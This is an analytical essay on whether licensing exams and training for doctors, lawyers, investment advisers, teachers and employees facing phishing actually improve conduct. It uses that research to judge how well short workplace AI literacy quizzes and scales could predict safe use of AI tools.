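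Small differences in mortality can also add up to many deaths. If the bottom quarter of doctors in the study by Gray and colleagues had done as well as the top quarter, about 320 fewer of their patients would have died within a week of admission over the three years. This estimate assumes that the bottom quarter treated a quarter of the patients and that the whole difference in mortality came from what the doctors knew.

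However, the exams behind this evidence are demanding. Candidates for the British physicians' diploma that Wakeford and colleagues studied answered 200 questions over six hours in the first part and 270 over nine hours in the second, and then took a clinical exam. They had also spent years learning the material. A twenty-minute AI quiz that nearly everyone passes has little in common with these exams except the format, so a vendor who cites the medical studies to support such a quiz is relying on evidence about a very different kind of test.

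### The dispute over the Pennsylvania study

Bryan Carmody, a physician and persistent critic of the Pennsylvania study, set out nine objections in *Journal Club*, a post on his blog, The Sheriff of Sodium. Some concern the size of the effects. By his reading, patient mortality differs by only 0.2 percentage points across two thirds of the doctors, and a score one standard deviation higher shortens the hospital stay by less than two hours. The researchers had compared the effect on mortality with that of low-dose aspirin for people who have already had a heart attack or stroke. Both descriptions can be right, because the difference hardly matters to someone choosing between two doctors but may matter to a state with hundreds of thousands of admissions.

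Carmody's more damaging objections concern confounding. Residency programmes select trainees partly on USMLE scores, so a student with a slightly better score may get better training and then a job in a better hospital. The benefit to patients would then come from the training and the hospital. Carmody also points to other results from the same statistical model, such as that having a female doctor was associated with 18% lower odds of death, compared with 5% lower odds for an exam score one standard deviation higher. He takes such results as a sign that the model doesn't fully account for which patients see which doctors.

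He considers it a fundamental problem that the study attributes each outcome to a single doctor, although colleagues cover shifts, specialists advise and radiologists read the scans. This objection seems weaker than he suggests. Randomly attributing patients to the wrong doctor makes a real relationship harder to detect but doesn't create a false one. Shared care could create a false one only if high scorers also tend to have better colleagues, which is again a question of differences between hospitals.

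The study also left out hospitalists, which Carmody finds especially hard to justify. Gray and colleagues, however, studied only hospitalists, compared them within hospitals, and still found lower mortality among the patients of high scorers. Their finding doesn't refute the argument about training, since a good residency could raise both a doctor's exam score and the quality of her care.

The closest thing to a reply is a reanalysis of the Pennsylvania data, though the reanalysis does not mention Carmody. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) used a multilevel model, which accounts for patients sharing doctors and doctors sharing hospitals. The data covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, and the result was almost the same as the original study's. A score one standard deviation higher was associated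 with 6% lower odds of death (confidence interval 1% to 11%).

The new model doesn't settle the question of confounding, for two reasons that are visible in its description:

- It treats differences between hospitals as random, which assumes that a hospital's quality is unrelated to its doctors' scores. Carmody's objection is that the two are related.
- It enters each patient's age and illness as a deviation from the average of the patient's group. That adjusts for differences within a group, but not for one doctor's patients being sicker on average than another's.

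Abulela and colleagues also estimated that about 12% of the variation in mortality was between hospitals and only 5% between doctors. Some of the variation between hospitals must reflect which patients they treat. Even a test that ranked the doctors perfectly could account for no more than the 5% between doctors.

### Who does the research

Carmody first objected that the researchers worked with the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps run the USMLE, and that candidates' fees paid for the study. He worries that researchers make many defensible choices and may favour the ones that suit them, though he doesn't allege misconduct. He cites an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

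Outsiders can't easily check the exam results because they don't have access to the scores. The 2025 reanalysis was also an NBME project and shares two authors with the original, although its authors declared no conflicts of interest. The Medical Council of Canada, which sets the Canadian exam, analysed the Alberta complaints. ABIM employs Gray, and another author of the hospitalist study is now its president. When that study came out, ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) said that "you can draw a straight line" from good exam performances to good patient outcomes, which is much more confident than an observational study allows.

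The same pattern recurred a year later with ABIM's newer assessment, which doctors take in instalments instead of one long exam. ABIM (2025) reported that patients of higher-scoring hospitalists were less likely to die within seven days. Almanac, a publication for medical educators, puts the difference between the top and bottom quarters at 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. But the patient data came from the two years before the doctors took the assessment, so they can show that better doctors score higher but not that taking the assessment improved care. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* calls the study an example of biased observational research and criticises ABIM for still lacking evidence that its programme improves outcomes.

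These incentives don't make the findings false. A British study by university researchers, as well as the exam bodies' own work, found at least the relationship with discipline. But an AI training company that validates its own certificate will have the same incentives, and usually far less data and no journal to review the analysis.

### High scorers who still miss things

Doctors with high exam scores can still fall far short in practice. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a sceptical review, describes a 2008 study of internists' care of patients with diabetes. The study defined good care as a blood sugar test, a cholesterol test and an eye examination. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the recertification exam were 17% more likely to get all three. Yet doctors who scored above 600, a very good result, met all three standards only 40% of the time, although they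 almost certainly knew that people with diabetes need eye examinations.

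## Does requiring an exam make practice safer?

An AI literacy mandate would make people sit an exam they could otherwise skip. The studies of doctors' scores can't show the effect of requiring an exam, because they compare doctors who all faced the same requirement. But American states and exam bodies have changed their rules for lawyers, investment advisers and schoolteachers, so similar people have entered the same profession with and without an exam, or with a different one.

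A requirement could make practice safer in at least four ways:

- Screening: people who fail don't get to do the work. This helps if they would have done more harm than the people who pass.
- Studying: people learn things for the exam that they later use.
- Signalling norms: candidates see from the exam what their profession takes seriously. They may then behave better even if they learn no new facts.
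- Deterrence: the fee, the study time and the risk of failing put some people off applying. This helps only if they are the people the public is better off without.

A licence may also discourage misconduct because its holder can lose it. But a lawyer licensed without an exam can lose hers just as easily, so this effect doesn't depend on the exam.

### Four states that ended an exemption

In nearly every American state, law graduates must pass the bar exam before they can practise. Many states used to exempt graduates of their own law schools, a rule called the diploma privilege. Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota and West Virginia abolished it in the 1980s, and Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, used these changes to estimate how requiring the exam affects lawyers' misconduct.

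He studied graduates of one law school in each state. He measured the share who later received a public sanction from a state disciplinary body, and compared graduates licensed before the change with those licensed afterwards. Sanctions might have become rarer or more common over those years anyway, so he made the same comparison for lawyers in nearby states that had kept their rules. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes. For example, if the share sanctioned had fallen by one percentage point at the four schools and by half a point in the nearby states, he would have estimated that the requirement lowered it by half a point.

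According to the article's conclusion, which TaxProf Blog reprints in its post *Rozema*, 1.7% of the lawyers who had entered without an exam had received a sanction within ten years, compared with between 0.8% and 2.0% of those who had passed one. Within 25 years, the exam requirement had reduced the share sanctioned from 5.1% to 3.9%, or 12 fewer lawyers in every 1,000.

Rozema describes this as similar rates for a decade and modest differences later. Markovic (2022) finds the delay suspicious in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, a study of Wisconsin in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*. He argues that if the exam improved conduct, the improvement should appear soon after lawyers sat it. But the early figures are too imprecise to show a delay. The fall from 5.1% to 3.9% is a reduction of about a quarter, and the same proportional reduction in the first decade would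 lower the rate from 1.7% to 1.3%, well inside Rozema's range. Public discipline also tends to come late. The average disciplined lawyer in Markovic's data had practised for more than 23 years.

Screening alone would have to be very accurate to reduce sanctions by a quarter. Suppose 1,000 graduates would all become lawyers if there were no exam, and 51 of them would receive a sanction within 25 years. Markovic cites an older national estimate that about 5% of graduates from accredited law schools never pass. If the exam keeps those 50 people out and changes nobody's conduct, a reduction of a quarter means that 37 of the remaining 950 lawyers receive a sanction. The other 14 must then be among the 50 who never passed, a rate of 28%, which is seven times the rate among those who did.

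The exam may keep out more people than this, because it also deters some from trying. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports another estimate by Rozema that bar exam requirements reduce the number of lawyers by 16%. At that figure, the people kept out would still need to be almost three times as likely to be sanctioned as other lawyers. For comparison, Markovic cites a Tennessee study in which lawyers who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first.

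Most states let candidates retake the bar exam as often as they like, so a high failure rate at one sitting does not show that the exam keeps many people out of practice. Almost 90% of 2017 graduates of accredited schools passed within two years, and the national record holder passed on his forty-eighth attempt. Regulators still often cite failure rates when they defend the exam as a screen. The Wyoming State Bar, for example, cites pass rates of 50%, 73% and 59% in three successive sittings as a sign that some graduates lack the minimum competence to practise. The people who fail and give up are not necessarily the least honest or able. In one national study, nearly 11% of Black candidates failed once and never tried again, compared with about 2% of white candidates, and Markovic attributes part of such gaps to the cost of preparing for another attempt.

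Rozema acknowledges other weaknesses in his estimate. He lacked individual records for graduates who were never in trouble, so he estimated their number from applicant counts and pass rates. The four states were also small, and lawyers in the comparison states may have worked in quite different markets.

The most serious problem is that the states changed other rules at about the same time. All four began to require a separate ethics exam, the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination (MPRE), and one tightened its character checks, so Rozema's estimate reflects the combined effect of these changes. In a larger study that Markovic cites, Rozema estimated that adopting the MPRE reduced misconduct by 20%. A 20% reduction would lower a sanction rate of 5.1% to 4.1%, leaving only 0.2 percentage points to attribute to the bar exam. This calculation is rough because the two studies use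 different data, but it suggests that the ethics exam could account for most of the effect.

A 20% reduction is surprisingly large for an exam with the MPRE's reputation. Yoon (2023), in *Student Learning and Incentives*, says that law students tell many stories about how little preparation it takes, although roughly 20% fail at the first attempt. Karp (2020) compared states and found no correlation between the strictness of their licensing exams, including the MPRE, and their rates of ethics violations. That finding is compatible with Rozema's estimate, because an exam could improve conduct even if raising the pass mark has no further effect. Comparisons between states are also unreliable, since states handle complaints and discipline differently.

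### Wisconsin's exempt lawyers

Wisconsin is the only state that still has a general diploma privilege. Graduates of its two law schools can practise without taking the bar exam, while graduates from elsewhere generally have to pass it. Markovic went through the state's public disciplinary decisions from 2005 to 2019 and matched 666 of them to a lawyer's registration. Exempt lawyers made up 62.9% of the state's active lawyers and 62.0% of the decisions, or 64.0% of the decisions when he left out lawyers based in other states. He concludes that the bar exam has no effect on misconduct.

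He also compared Wisconsin with other states. Clients and others filed 7.4 complaints a year for every 100 lawyers there, compared with an average of 7.3, and the authorities brought charges about half as often as elsewhere. This comparison is much weaker because complaint rates vary widely even among states that require a bar exam. Arizona has more than four times as many complaints per lawyer as Delaware.

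The ethics exam (the MPRE) is the most interesting possible reason why Markovic's and Rozema's results differ. Wisconsin doesn't require it of anyone, so Markovic compared lawyers who had taken the bar exam with lawyers who hadn't. Rozema compared lawyers who had to pass both exams with lawyers who had to pass neither. Both results make sense if the bar exam does little to make practice safer and the ethics exam does more.

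There are other possible explanations. Wisconsin's pass mark is low, so its exam may screen out few people. The two groups also attended different law schools, and Wisconsin's lawyers think highly of the two local ones. If the exempt lawyers would have behaved better anyway, the exam could have improved the others' conduct enough to make the two groups similar. Markovic looked for such differences by comparing 50 lawyers from each group, and found that 18% of the exempt lawyers worked for large firms, compared with 10% of the others. Lawyers in large firms are less likely to face discipline, so a real difference would make the exempt group's record look better, but samples of 50 are too small to show whether there is one.

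The two studies may be consistent with each other. In Markovic's in-state counts, the disciplinary rate was about 5% higher for exempt lawyers than for the others. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 12% lower to 25% higher, and the range should be a little wider because some lawyers appear in the data more than once. In Rozema's study, the rate after 25 years was 31% higher for lawyers admitted without an exam. That is just outside Markovic's range, but Rozema's estimate also has a margin of error.

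Neither study shows much about the quality of legal work. Only 12.9% of the Wisconsin decisions involved incompetence, and the share was 4% in a Connecticut study that Markovic cites. Lawyers are sanctioned mainly for things like neglecting clients or mishandling their money. A bar exam could raise the standard of legal advice considerably without changing the number of sanctions.

### Fewer ethics questions for investment advisers

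A change in what an exam covers can be more informative than a change in who has to take it. Many American investment advisers qualify by passing the Series 66 exam, which has one section on rules and ethics and another on technical matters such as financial ratios and types of investment. In January 2010, the share of the exam covering rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) shows that each question in the new exam counts for 1%, so the change amounts to about thirty questions.

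*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed the old exam with advisers who had passed the new one and worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Its data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives between 2007 and 2017. Advisers who had passed the old exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

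Everyone in this comparison passed an exam, so the study can't show whether having an exam is better than having none. It can show the effect of what people studied and the norms they took from it. MIT Sloan's press release *Can ethics be taught?* (2019) reports a similar pattern for fraud, theft and deception. People don't need an exam to learn that theft is against the rules, so the researchers infer that the old exam changed what advisers considered acceptable. They also found that advisers who had passed it were more likely to leave firms in the middle of a scandal. According to Walsh's MIT Sloan article, also titled *Can ethics be taught?*, these advisers were even 6.5% more likely to leave firms before a major scandal broke.

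Screening is harder to rule out. An exam with more ethics questions might fail different people or attract different candidates, although the researchers conclude that selection doesn't explain the result. The pass mark also rose from 71% to 75% on the day the content changed, according to *Higher Passing Scores Required on the 65 and 66 exams!* (2009), a post by the exam-preparation company Pass the Test. A higher pass mark should, if anything, have made the later group safer, but that group behaved worse.

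The comparison may still be confounded because the two groups qualified at different times, one of them before or during the financial crisis. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, says the researchers controlled for experience and the firm's reputation. That helps, but people who became advisers in 2008 may have differed from those who did in 2012 in ways that no control captures. Sutherland also notes that the team didn't measure whether the extra technical questions led to better investment advice. If they did, the new exam had benefits for clients as well as harms.

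The least experienced advisers responded most to the amount of ethics on their exam. Those who had already engaged in misconduct, or had spent several years in the industry, responded least or not at all. The exam also made less difference in firms where misconduct was common.

This is the most encouraging study of the group for AI literacy, because it suggests that the content of a written exam can change behaviour years later. It is most relevant to rules that people break knowingly, such as a ban on pasting clients' data into an unapproved chatbot. It's much less clear that a stronger sense of acceptable conduct would help a recruiter notice a good candidate in 212th place, because a recruiter who overlooks him hasn't decided to do anything wrong.

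### Teacher tests and who applies

Research on teacher testing is mainly about who enters the profession. By 1999, 43 American states required prospective teachers to pass a test. In *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?*, the economists Angrist and Guryan used a national survey to estimate how these requirements affected teachers' pay and quality, as measured by educational background. Testing raised wages by 3 to 5% and had no observable effect on quality, according to *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

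Economists would expect pay to rise when a test makes a profession harder to enter. The lack of any effect on quality is more surprising, since a test should at least keep out people who can't pass it. Angrist and Guryan explain that a test sets a minimum for the skills it measures, but applicants also have to spend time and money on it, so fewer people want to teach, and some of those put off may be good teachers.

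*The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) sets this out as a model, which measures a person's quality by the wage she could earn outside teaching. Getting a licence is a burden for everyone, but a heavier one for weaker candidates because they find the requirements harder. When a state makes its requirements stricter, some weak candidates give up because the licence is now too much trouble. Some of the strongest give up too, because they have well-paid alternatives and even a small extra burden can lead them to choose other work. The profession can then lose people at both ends of the quality range while its average quality stays the same.

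An average can therefore hide an improvement at the bottom, where a safety regulator would most want to see one. Larsen and colleagues looked for such an improvement in data on 26,280 teachers and 37 kinds of state requirement between 1991 and 2007. They measured quality by the average admission test score at the college a teacher had attended. When requirements became stricter by one standard deviation, quality at the tenth percentile of secondary school teachers rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Quality at the top did not fall significantly, and the study detected no effect among elementary school teachers.

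This is decent evidence that licensing rules can screen candidates, but the rules studied mostly concerned academic coursework. Test requirements had no robust effect on average quality or on either end of the quality distribution. One possible reason is that people can cram for a test and retake it, while months of coursework are harder to get through without ability or commitment.

Studies like these can detect screening and deterrence, which change who becomes a teacher, but not the effects of studying or norms. Studying for a licensing test doesn't change which college a teacher attended, even if it makes her much better in the classroom. The Archbridge Institute, a think tank, examined student outcomes after states made their teacher tests tougher. It found little evidence of improvement, along with fewer new teachers and more reported shortages.

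### People who already have the job

Most people an AI literacy mandate would cover already have jobs and can keep using AI if they fail the exam, which removes much of the case for screening. Their employer could withdraw their access to the AI system, but may prefer to offer a resit if it has a deadline to meet.

Governments can require people already in a job to pass an exam. In 2010 Washington State introduced a licensing test for newly tenured teachers, who normally had to pass it within five years. Cowan and Goldhaber (2018) studied that rule and noted that such assessments often predict how effective a teacher is, but that there is relatively little evidence on how certification requirements change the workforce.

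Deterrence could even backfire among existing staff. An employee who dreads the exam for the approved AI system probably won't resign, but she may avoid the system, which does no harm if her work doesn't need it, or quietly use a private AI account instead.

Studying and norms could both carry over to AI, since an exam can teach people something or show them what their employer cares about however long they have worked there. But the advisers who had spent several years in their industry responded least to the ethics questions, and it isn't clear how this applies to AI. An accountant with twenty years' experience who started using a chatbot last month is a beginner with the tool, but she has old habits about how carefully to check figures. She might still learn a lot from an exam if the advisers responded less because they already knew the rules, but she probably wouldn't if it was because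 their habits were fixed.

Training without an exam may work about as well for people like her. *Is MCLE A Good Thing*, a study of mandatory continuing education for practising lawyers, reports a significant fall in disciplinary cases. Markovic cites another study that linked compulsory ethics training to fewer charges against lawyers. But internists in states with heavy continuing education requirements faced discipline about as often as those in states with light ones.

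The employer's conduct probably matters as much as either. Among the advisers, ethics questions made less difference in firms where misconduct was common, presumably because people learned from their colleagues what was acceptable. The recruiter may learn to question the ranking when she studies for an AI exam, but if her manager praises whoever finishes a shortlist first, she will soon stop questioning it.

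## Job knowledge, safety knowledge and behaviour at work

Most of the people an AI literacy duty covers work in shops, offices and call centres. Unlike doctors, lawyers and investment advisers, they have no professional board that records their mistakes. But psychologists have studied employees like them for about a century, mostly to help firms decide whom to hire. Other researchers have studied why some people work more safely than others, and whether training stops staff from clicking on fraudulent emails.

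### Tests of job knowledge

A job knowledge test covers what people need to know for a particular job, such as wiring rules for an electrician. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 methods of choosing employees in *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology*, and estimated that job knowledge scores correlate 0.48 with overall job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compared the 1998 estimates with those from their 2022 review, which had found that many earlier corrections for range restriction were too large.

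| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Situational judgement tests | not included | 0.26 | about 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

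In a work sample, a candidate does part of the job while someone marks her. In a situational judgement test, she is given a problem at work and says how to handle it. Some of these tests are about what a person should do and others about what she would do, and both kinds have an average correlation of 0.26 with job performance.

The revision lowered the estimated correlation with job performance by only 0.08 for written job knowledge tests, which now rank second, but by 0.21 for work samples. Their correlation is now 0.40, so job knowledge test scores account for 16% of the variation in job performance, whereas years of experience account for less than 1%. The table doesn't show that a written exam is better than a practical one, because the averages come from different sets of studies and the ranges overlap heavily.

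Critics replied that range restriction can matter even in studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but argue that this is unusual, because the firm must have hired at most a tenth of its applicants, using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test under study. They also report that many practitioners were relieved by the lower figures because they had never matched the old ones in their own firms. For job knowledge tests the dispute matters fairly little, since at either 0.40 or 0.48 a firm could justify using a test to help choose staff, but not assuming that everyone who passes does the job well.

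The 0.40 estimate is for job knowledge tests and doesn't apply to a general AI literacy quiz on what machine learning is. The methods that did best in the revised ranking are specific to individual jobs. A job knowledge test for the recruiter with the ranked list would cover how her tool treats career breaks and foreign qualifications.

The outcome measure is also different. These studies predict overall performance, usually as rated by a supervisor, and it is often unclear what the supervisor took into account. A recruiter who fills vacancies quickly because she never opens the CVs may still get an excellent rating.

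### From safety knowledge to accidents

Research on workplace safety is more relevant. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from factories, hospitals, mines, offshore platforms and other workplaces. It separated safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards, from accidents and injuries. Its correlations are corrected for unreliable measurement.

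| Relationship | Correlation | Samples | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge and safe behaviour | 0.61 | 9 | 2,893 |
| Safety motivation and safe behaviour | 0.57 | 5 | 1,393 |
| Safe behaviour and accidents or injuries | −0.31 | 6 | 1,876 |
| Safety knowledge and accidents or injuries | −0.11 | 3 | 461 |

Knowledge accounts for 37% of the variation in behaviour, behaviour for about 10% of the variation in accidents, and knowledge for only about 1% of the variation in accidents. The last estimate is very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is −0.33 to 0.12) and is compatible with no relationship. As a rough check, if knowledge prevents accidents only by changing behaviour, its correlation with accidents should be the product of the other two correlations, 0.61 × −0.31 = −0.19, which would still account for under 4% of the variation in accidents.

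The relationship weakens partly because accidents depend on luck. A worker who removes the guard from a saw usually gets through the day unhurt, and a careful worker can be hit by someone else's forklift. Similarly, a recruiter who accepts every AI ranking without reading it will often end up with a reasonable shortlist, because the ranking is often reasonable.

Poor injury records also weaken it. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2016) cites a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or losing a bonus.

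Hardly any of the data behind the 0.61 correlation come from exams, so it supports knowledge exams less strongly than its size suggests. In eight of the nine samples, workers rated both their own knowledge and their own behaviour. Workers who think of themselves as careful will probably rate themselves highly on both, which inflates the correlation. In the ninth, a sample of hazardous-waste workers, the researchers measured knowledge from records and had supervisors rate behaviour.

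Christian and colleagues doubt that self-reports distort the results much, because safety climate (how seriously people think their workplace takes safety) correlates at least as strongly with official injury records as with injuries that workers report themselves. But they don't make this comparison for safety knowledge, and the correlation for a written exam would probably be lower than 0.61.

Accidents correlated most strongly with a work group's shared safety climate (−0.39), and almost as strongly with management's commitment to safety (−0.36). These figures compare groups, and averaging over a group removes a lot of individual noise, so they don't show that climate matters three times as much as knowledge. Individual workers' perceptions of the climate correlated with accidents at only −0.14. Still, a firm whose workers do well on exams could have a poor safety climate.

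### Phishing emails as a parallel

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Training against them resembles AI literacy training, because staff learn warning signs, may pass a quiz, and later have to spot a plausible fake while doing other work. Employers can send harmless fakes and record who clicks, so researchers don't have to rely on questionnaires.

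In a meta-analysis of 69 studies of cybersecurity training, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) found that training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar predictors of behaviour by 1.02 standard deviations. Behaviour improved by 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval includes quite large improvements, so their description of the result as a clear inability to change behaviour is too strong. But the best estimate for behaviour is only about a third of the estimate for knowledge and attitudes.

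The best single trial comes from UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 19,789 employees, whom the health system had randomly divided into five groups. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or about that email. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

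Averaged over the ten emails, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Click rates varied far more between emails, from under 2% for a request to update a password to 31% for a supposed change in vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to the click rate for the vacation email (31.0% in the control group and 30.8% in the trained groups), but it cut the rate for a warning about a login account from 3.4% to 1.1%.

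The 1.7 points measure the effect of running the programme, and studying the material would have a larger effect. Only people who clicked saw a training page, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who did not finish theirs.

Ho and colleagues think some of this was learning, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who didn't. That argument isn't conclusive, since people had to answer every question to complete the interactive version, and those who did may already have been more careful.

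The health system also required yearly security training with videos and short quizzes. This is much closer to an AI literacy programme, and its results are more discouraging. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't done it for over a year. Everyone in the comparison had been told to take the training, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. But earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review suggest such a benefit is unlikely, since scores on security quizzes rose after training and returned to their old level within four or five months.

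Other trials have produced both better and worse results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees in which those who got training clicked more often than those who got none. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a more favourable field experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher (2017) with 355 university students and staff. Some got extra training in rules for spotting phishing, and others got mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about what an email is asking them to do. Later, 13.4% of the group trained in rules responded to a fake email, compared with 7.5% of the mindfulness group, which also did better than people with no training.

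In a sample of that size, the gap between 13.4% and 7.5% is probably ten people or fewer, so the study needs repeating with a larger sample. If the gap remains, it suggests teaching people a habit instead of more rules, and a knowledge test would be a poor way to check whether they had acquired the habit.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a larger improvement, with susceptibility falling by 52% over six to eight months of fake emails with immediate feedback. Its authors accept that their design did not remove all confounding.

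The value of a small improvement depends on the kind of harm. If 30 employees receive the same phishing email and decide independently whether to click, the chance that at least one clicks is 99% when the click rate is 14% and 98% when it is 12%. One click may be enough for an attacker. AI errors often do separate harm to separate people, so if training cut the share of errors that staff let through from 14% to 12%, it would prevent a seventh of the harm, which would be well worth a short course.

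The comparison with phishing is also imperfect because AI errors look harder to guard against. An employee can ignore a doubtful email in a second and lose nothing. To check a doubtful AI summary, she has to read the original document, and she may need to know the subject well to spot the errors.

### Why people don't do what they know

Part of the explanation is that an exam measures people at their best. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what someone can do with full effort, from typical performance, which is their average over a long period. As an example of maximum performance, they describe American army research from the 1980s in which soldiers did set tasks, such as repairing a radio, while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most soldiers presumably tried hard while the observer was there. Typical performance depends on effort as well as knowledge,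 and people don't work at full effort all year.

Typical performance also takes longer to measure. In a study of supermarket cashiers that Sackett and colleagues cite, one week's scanning speed had a reliability of 0.80, and the average of four separate weeks had 0.95. But scanning is very repetitive, and a few weeks of observation might not be enough for someone who uses AI on a different task every day.

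Time pressure is the most obvious reason people perform below their best, although the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. In the studies that Christian and colleagues combined, workers who reported more pressure behaved only slightly less safely (a correlation of −0.14). The correlation for whole work groups was −0.35, but that figure comes from just three samples. Perhaps experienced workers find ways to stay safe in a hurry. A recruiter with 36 seconds per application can't do the same, because reading a CV properly takes longer.

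Habit probably matters a lot with AI. People get used to accepting output from a good AI system because most of it is usable, just as they get used to clicking on links in work emails because most are genuine. Each time nothing goes wrong, checking seems a little more pointless. An exam question about hallucination interrupts this habit only briefly, because people then go back to seeing mostly correct answers from the chatbot.

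Incentives also affect behaviour. Ho and colleagues cite a smaller follow-up to the 15-month study, in which employees who got phishing training later did no better than those who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. If that finding is right, much of the benefit of training may come from reminding people that someone is watching. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that many training programmes don't account for what motivates people's behaviour. For the recruiter, praise for fast shortlists can outweigh what she learned in training.

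Some people know what to do and want to do it, but lack the authority. If a recruiter needs her manager's permission to move a candidate up, and getting it takes two days, she'll soon stop asking, and retraining her wouldn't help.

An exam pass is therefore worth more in some workplaces than in others. Sackett has argued that a firm can sensibly choose people for their maximum performance if its training, leadership and culture bring daily work close to that level. An employer that gives staff time to check AI output, and supports them when they reject it, can reasonably expect them to use what they know.

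### What this means for a one-off AI quiz

A quiz at the end of an AI course tests people when they know the most and are paying the most attention. If AI knowledge fades as fast as knowledge about phishing, a certificate earned in January is weak evidence of what its holder knows in June. Repeating the quiz every year may not help much, judging by the annual training in San Diego.

These studies don't show how well such a quiz would predict safe practice. Suppose the correlation were 0.30, which seems generous for twenty general questions. If safe practice were related to AI incidents as safe behaviour is to accidents (−0.31), quiz scores would correlate 0.30 × −0.31 = −0.09 with incidents and account for less than 1% of the variation in them. The quiz would probably not reduce incidents noticeably.

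A quiz is more useful where ignorance is the main obstacle to safe behaviour. Some staff may not know which chatbot their employer has approved, or that they mustn't paste customers' details into the others. A few questions will identify these staff, who can follow the rules with almost no effort once they know them. But checking AI output takes time on every task, so a correct answer about the need to check is much weaker evidence that anyone does it.

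## What AI literacy tests measure

The correlation of 0.30 between quiz scores and safe practice was an assumption. Researchers have published various AI literacy questionnaires and tests, any of which could be the basis for a certificate. Some of their data can show how reasonable the assumption was.

### Self-ratings and knowledge tests

Most AI literacy scales rely on self-ratings. Lintner found 16 scales up to mid-2024, in a review that Verí (2026) builds on in *Beyond AI Literacy*. Thirteen used self-ratings, and only three scored people on what they could answer or do.

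Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023) ask people to rate themselves from 0 to 10 on the 34 statements of the *Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale*, usually called MAILS. One statement is that they can control their euphoria when they use AI. In *MAILS*, Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) cut the scale to ten statements, including one about being able to assess the advantages and disadvantages of using AI. SNAIL, another self-rating scale, has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application (*Beyond Tool Adoption*, 2026).

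A knowledge test has right and wrong answers. Here are three invented ways to assess one skill, checking an AI summary of a contract:

- Self-rating: "I can tell when an AI summary needs checking." The employee gives herself a mark from 0 to 10.
- Knowledge test: "An AI summary says that the notice period is 30 days. What is the best way to check this?" She can choose to ask the AI whether it is sure, ask a second AI, or read the clause in the contract.
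- Practical test: She gets the contract and the summary, along with several other jobs to finish by noon. The contract says 90 days, and nobody mentions the notice period.

*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024), a multiple-choice test of generative AI literacy, includes a real question much like the second one. An AI tool has summarised a research paper, and the student must choose the next step. The sensible choice is to check the original paper, and 72% of students in a pilot chose it. Other questions cover bias in AI hiring tools and the privacy of personal data, so the test is at least partly about safe practice.

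Some questions are more technical. Only 27% of the pilot group picked the right description of how a large language model generates text. GLAT also asks about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks things up in a set of documents before it answers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that a wrong answer to a question like this may show only that a teacher doesn't know the jargon. A recruiter could also get such questions wrong and still be good at spotting a bad ranking.

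Questions also go out of date. One GLAT question asks whether a language model is likely to accurately summarize the latest market trends in real time. It tests whether students know that a model's training data stops at some date. Many chatbots now search the web, so a well-informed employee could have a good reason to choose the answer scored as wrong.

### How precise the scores are

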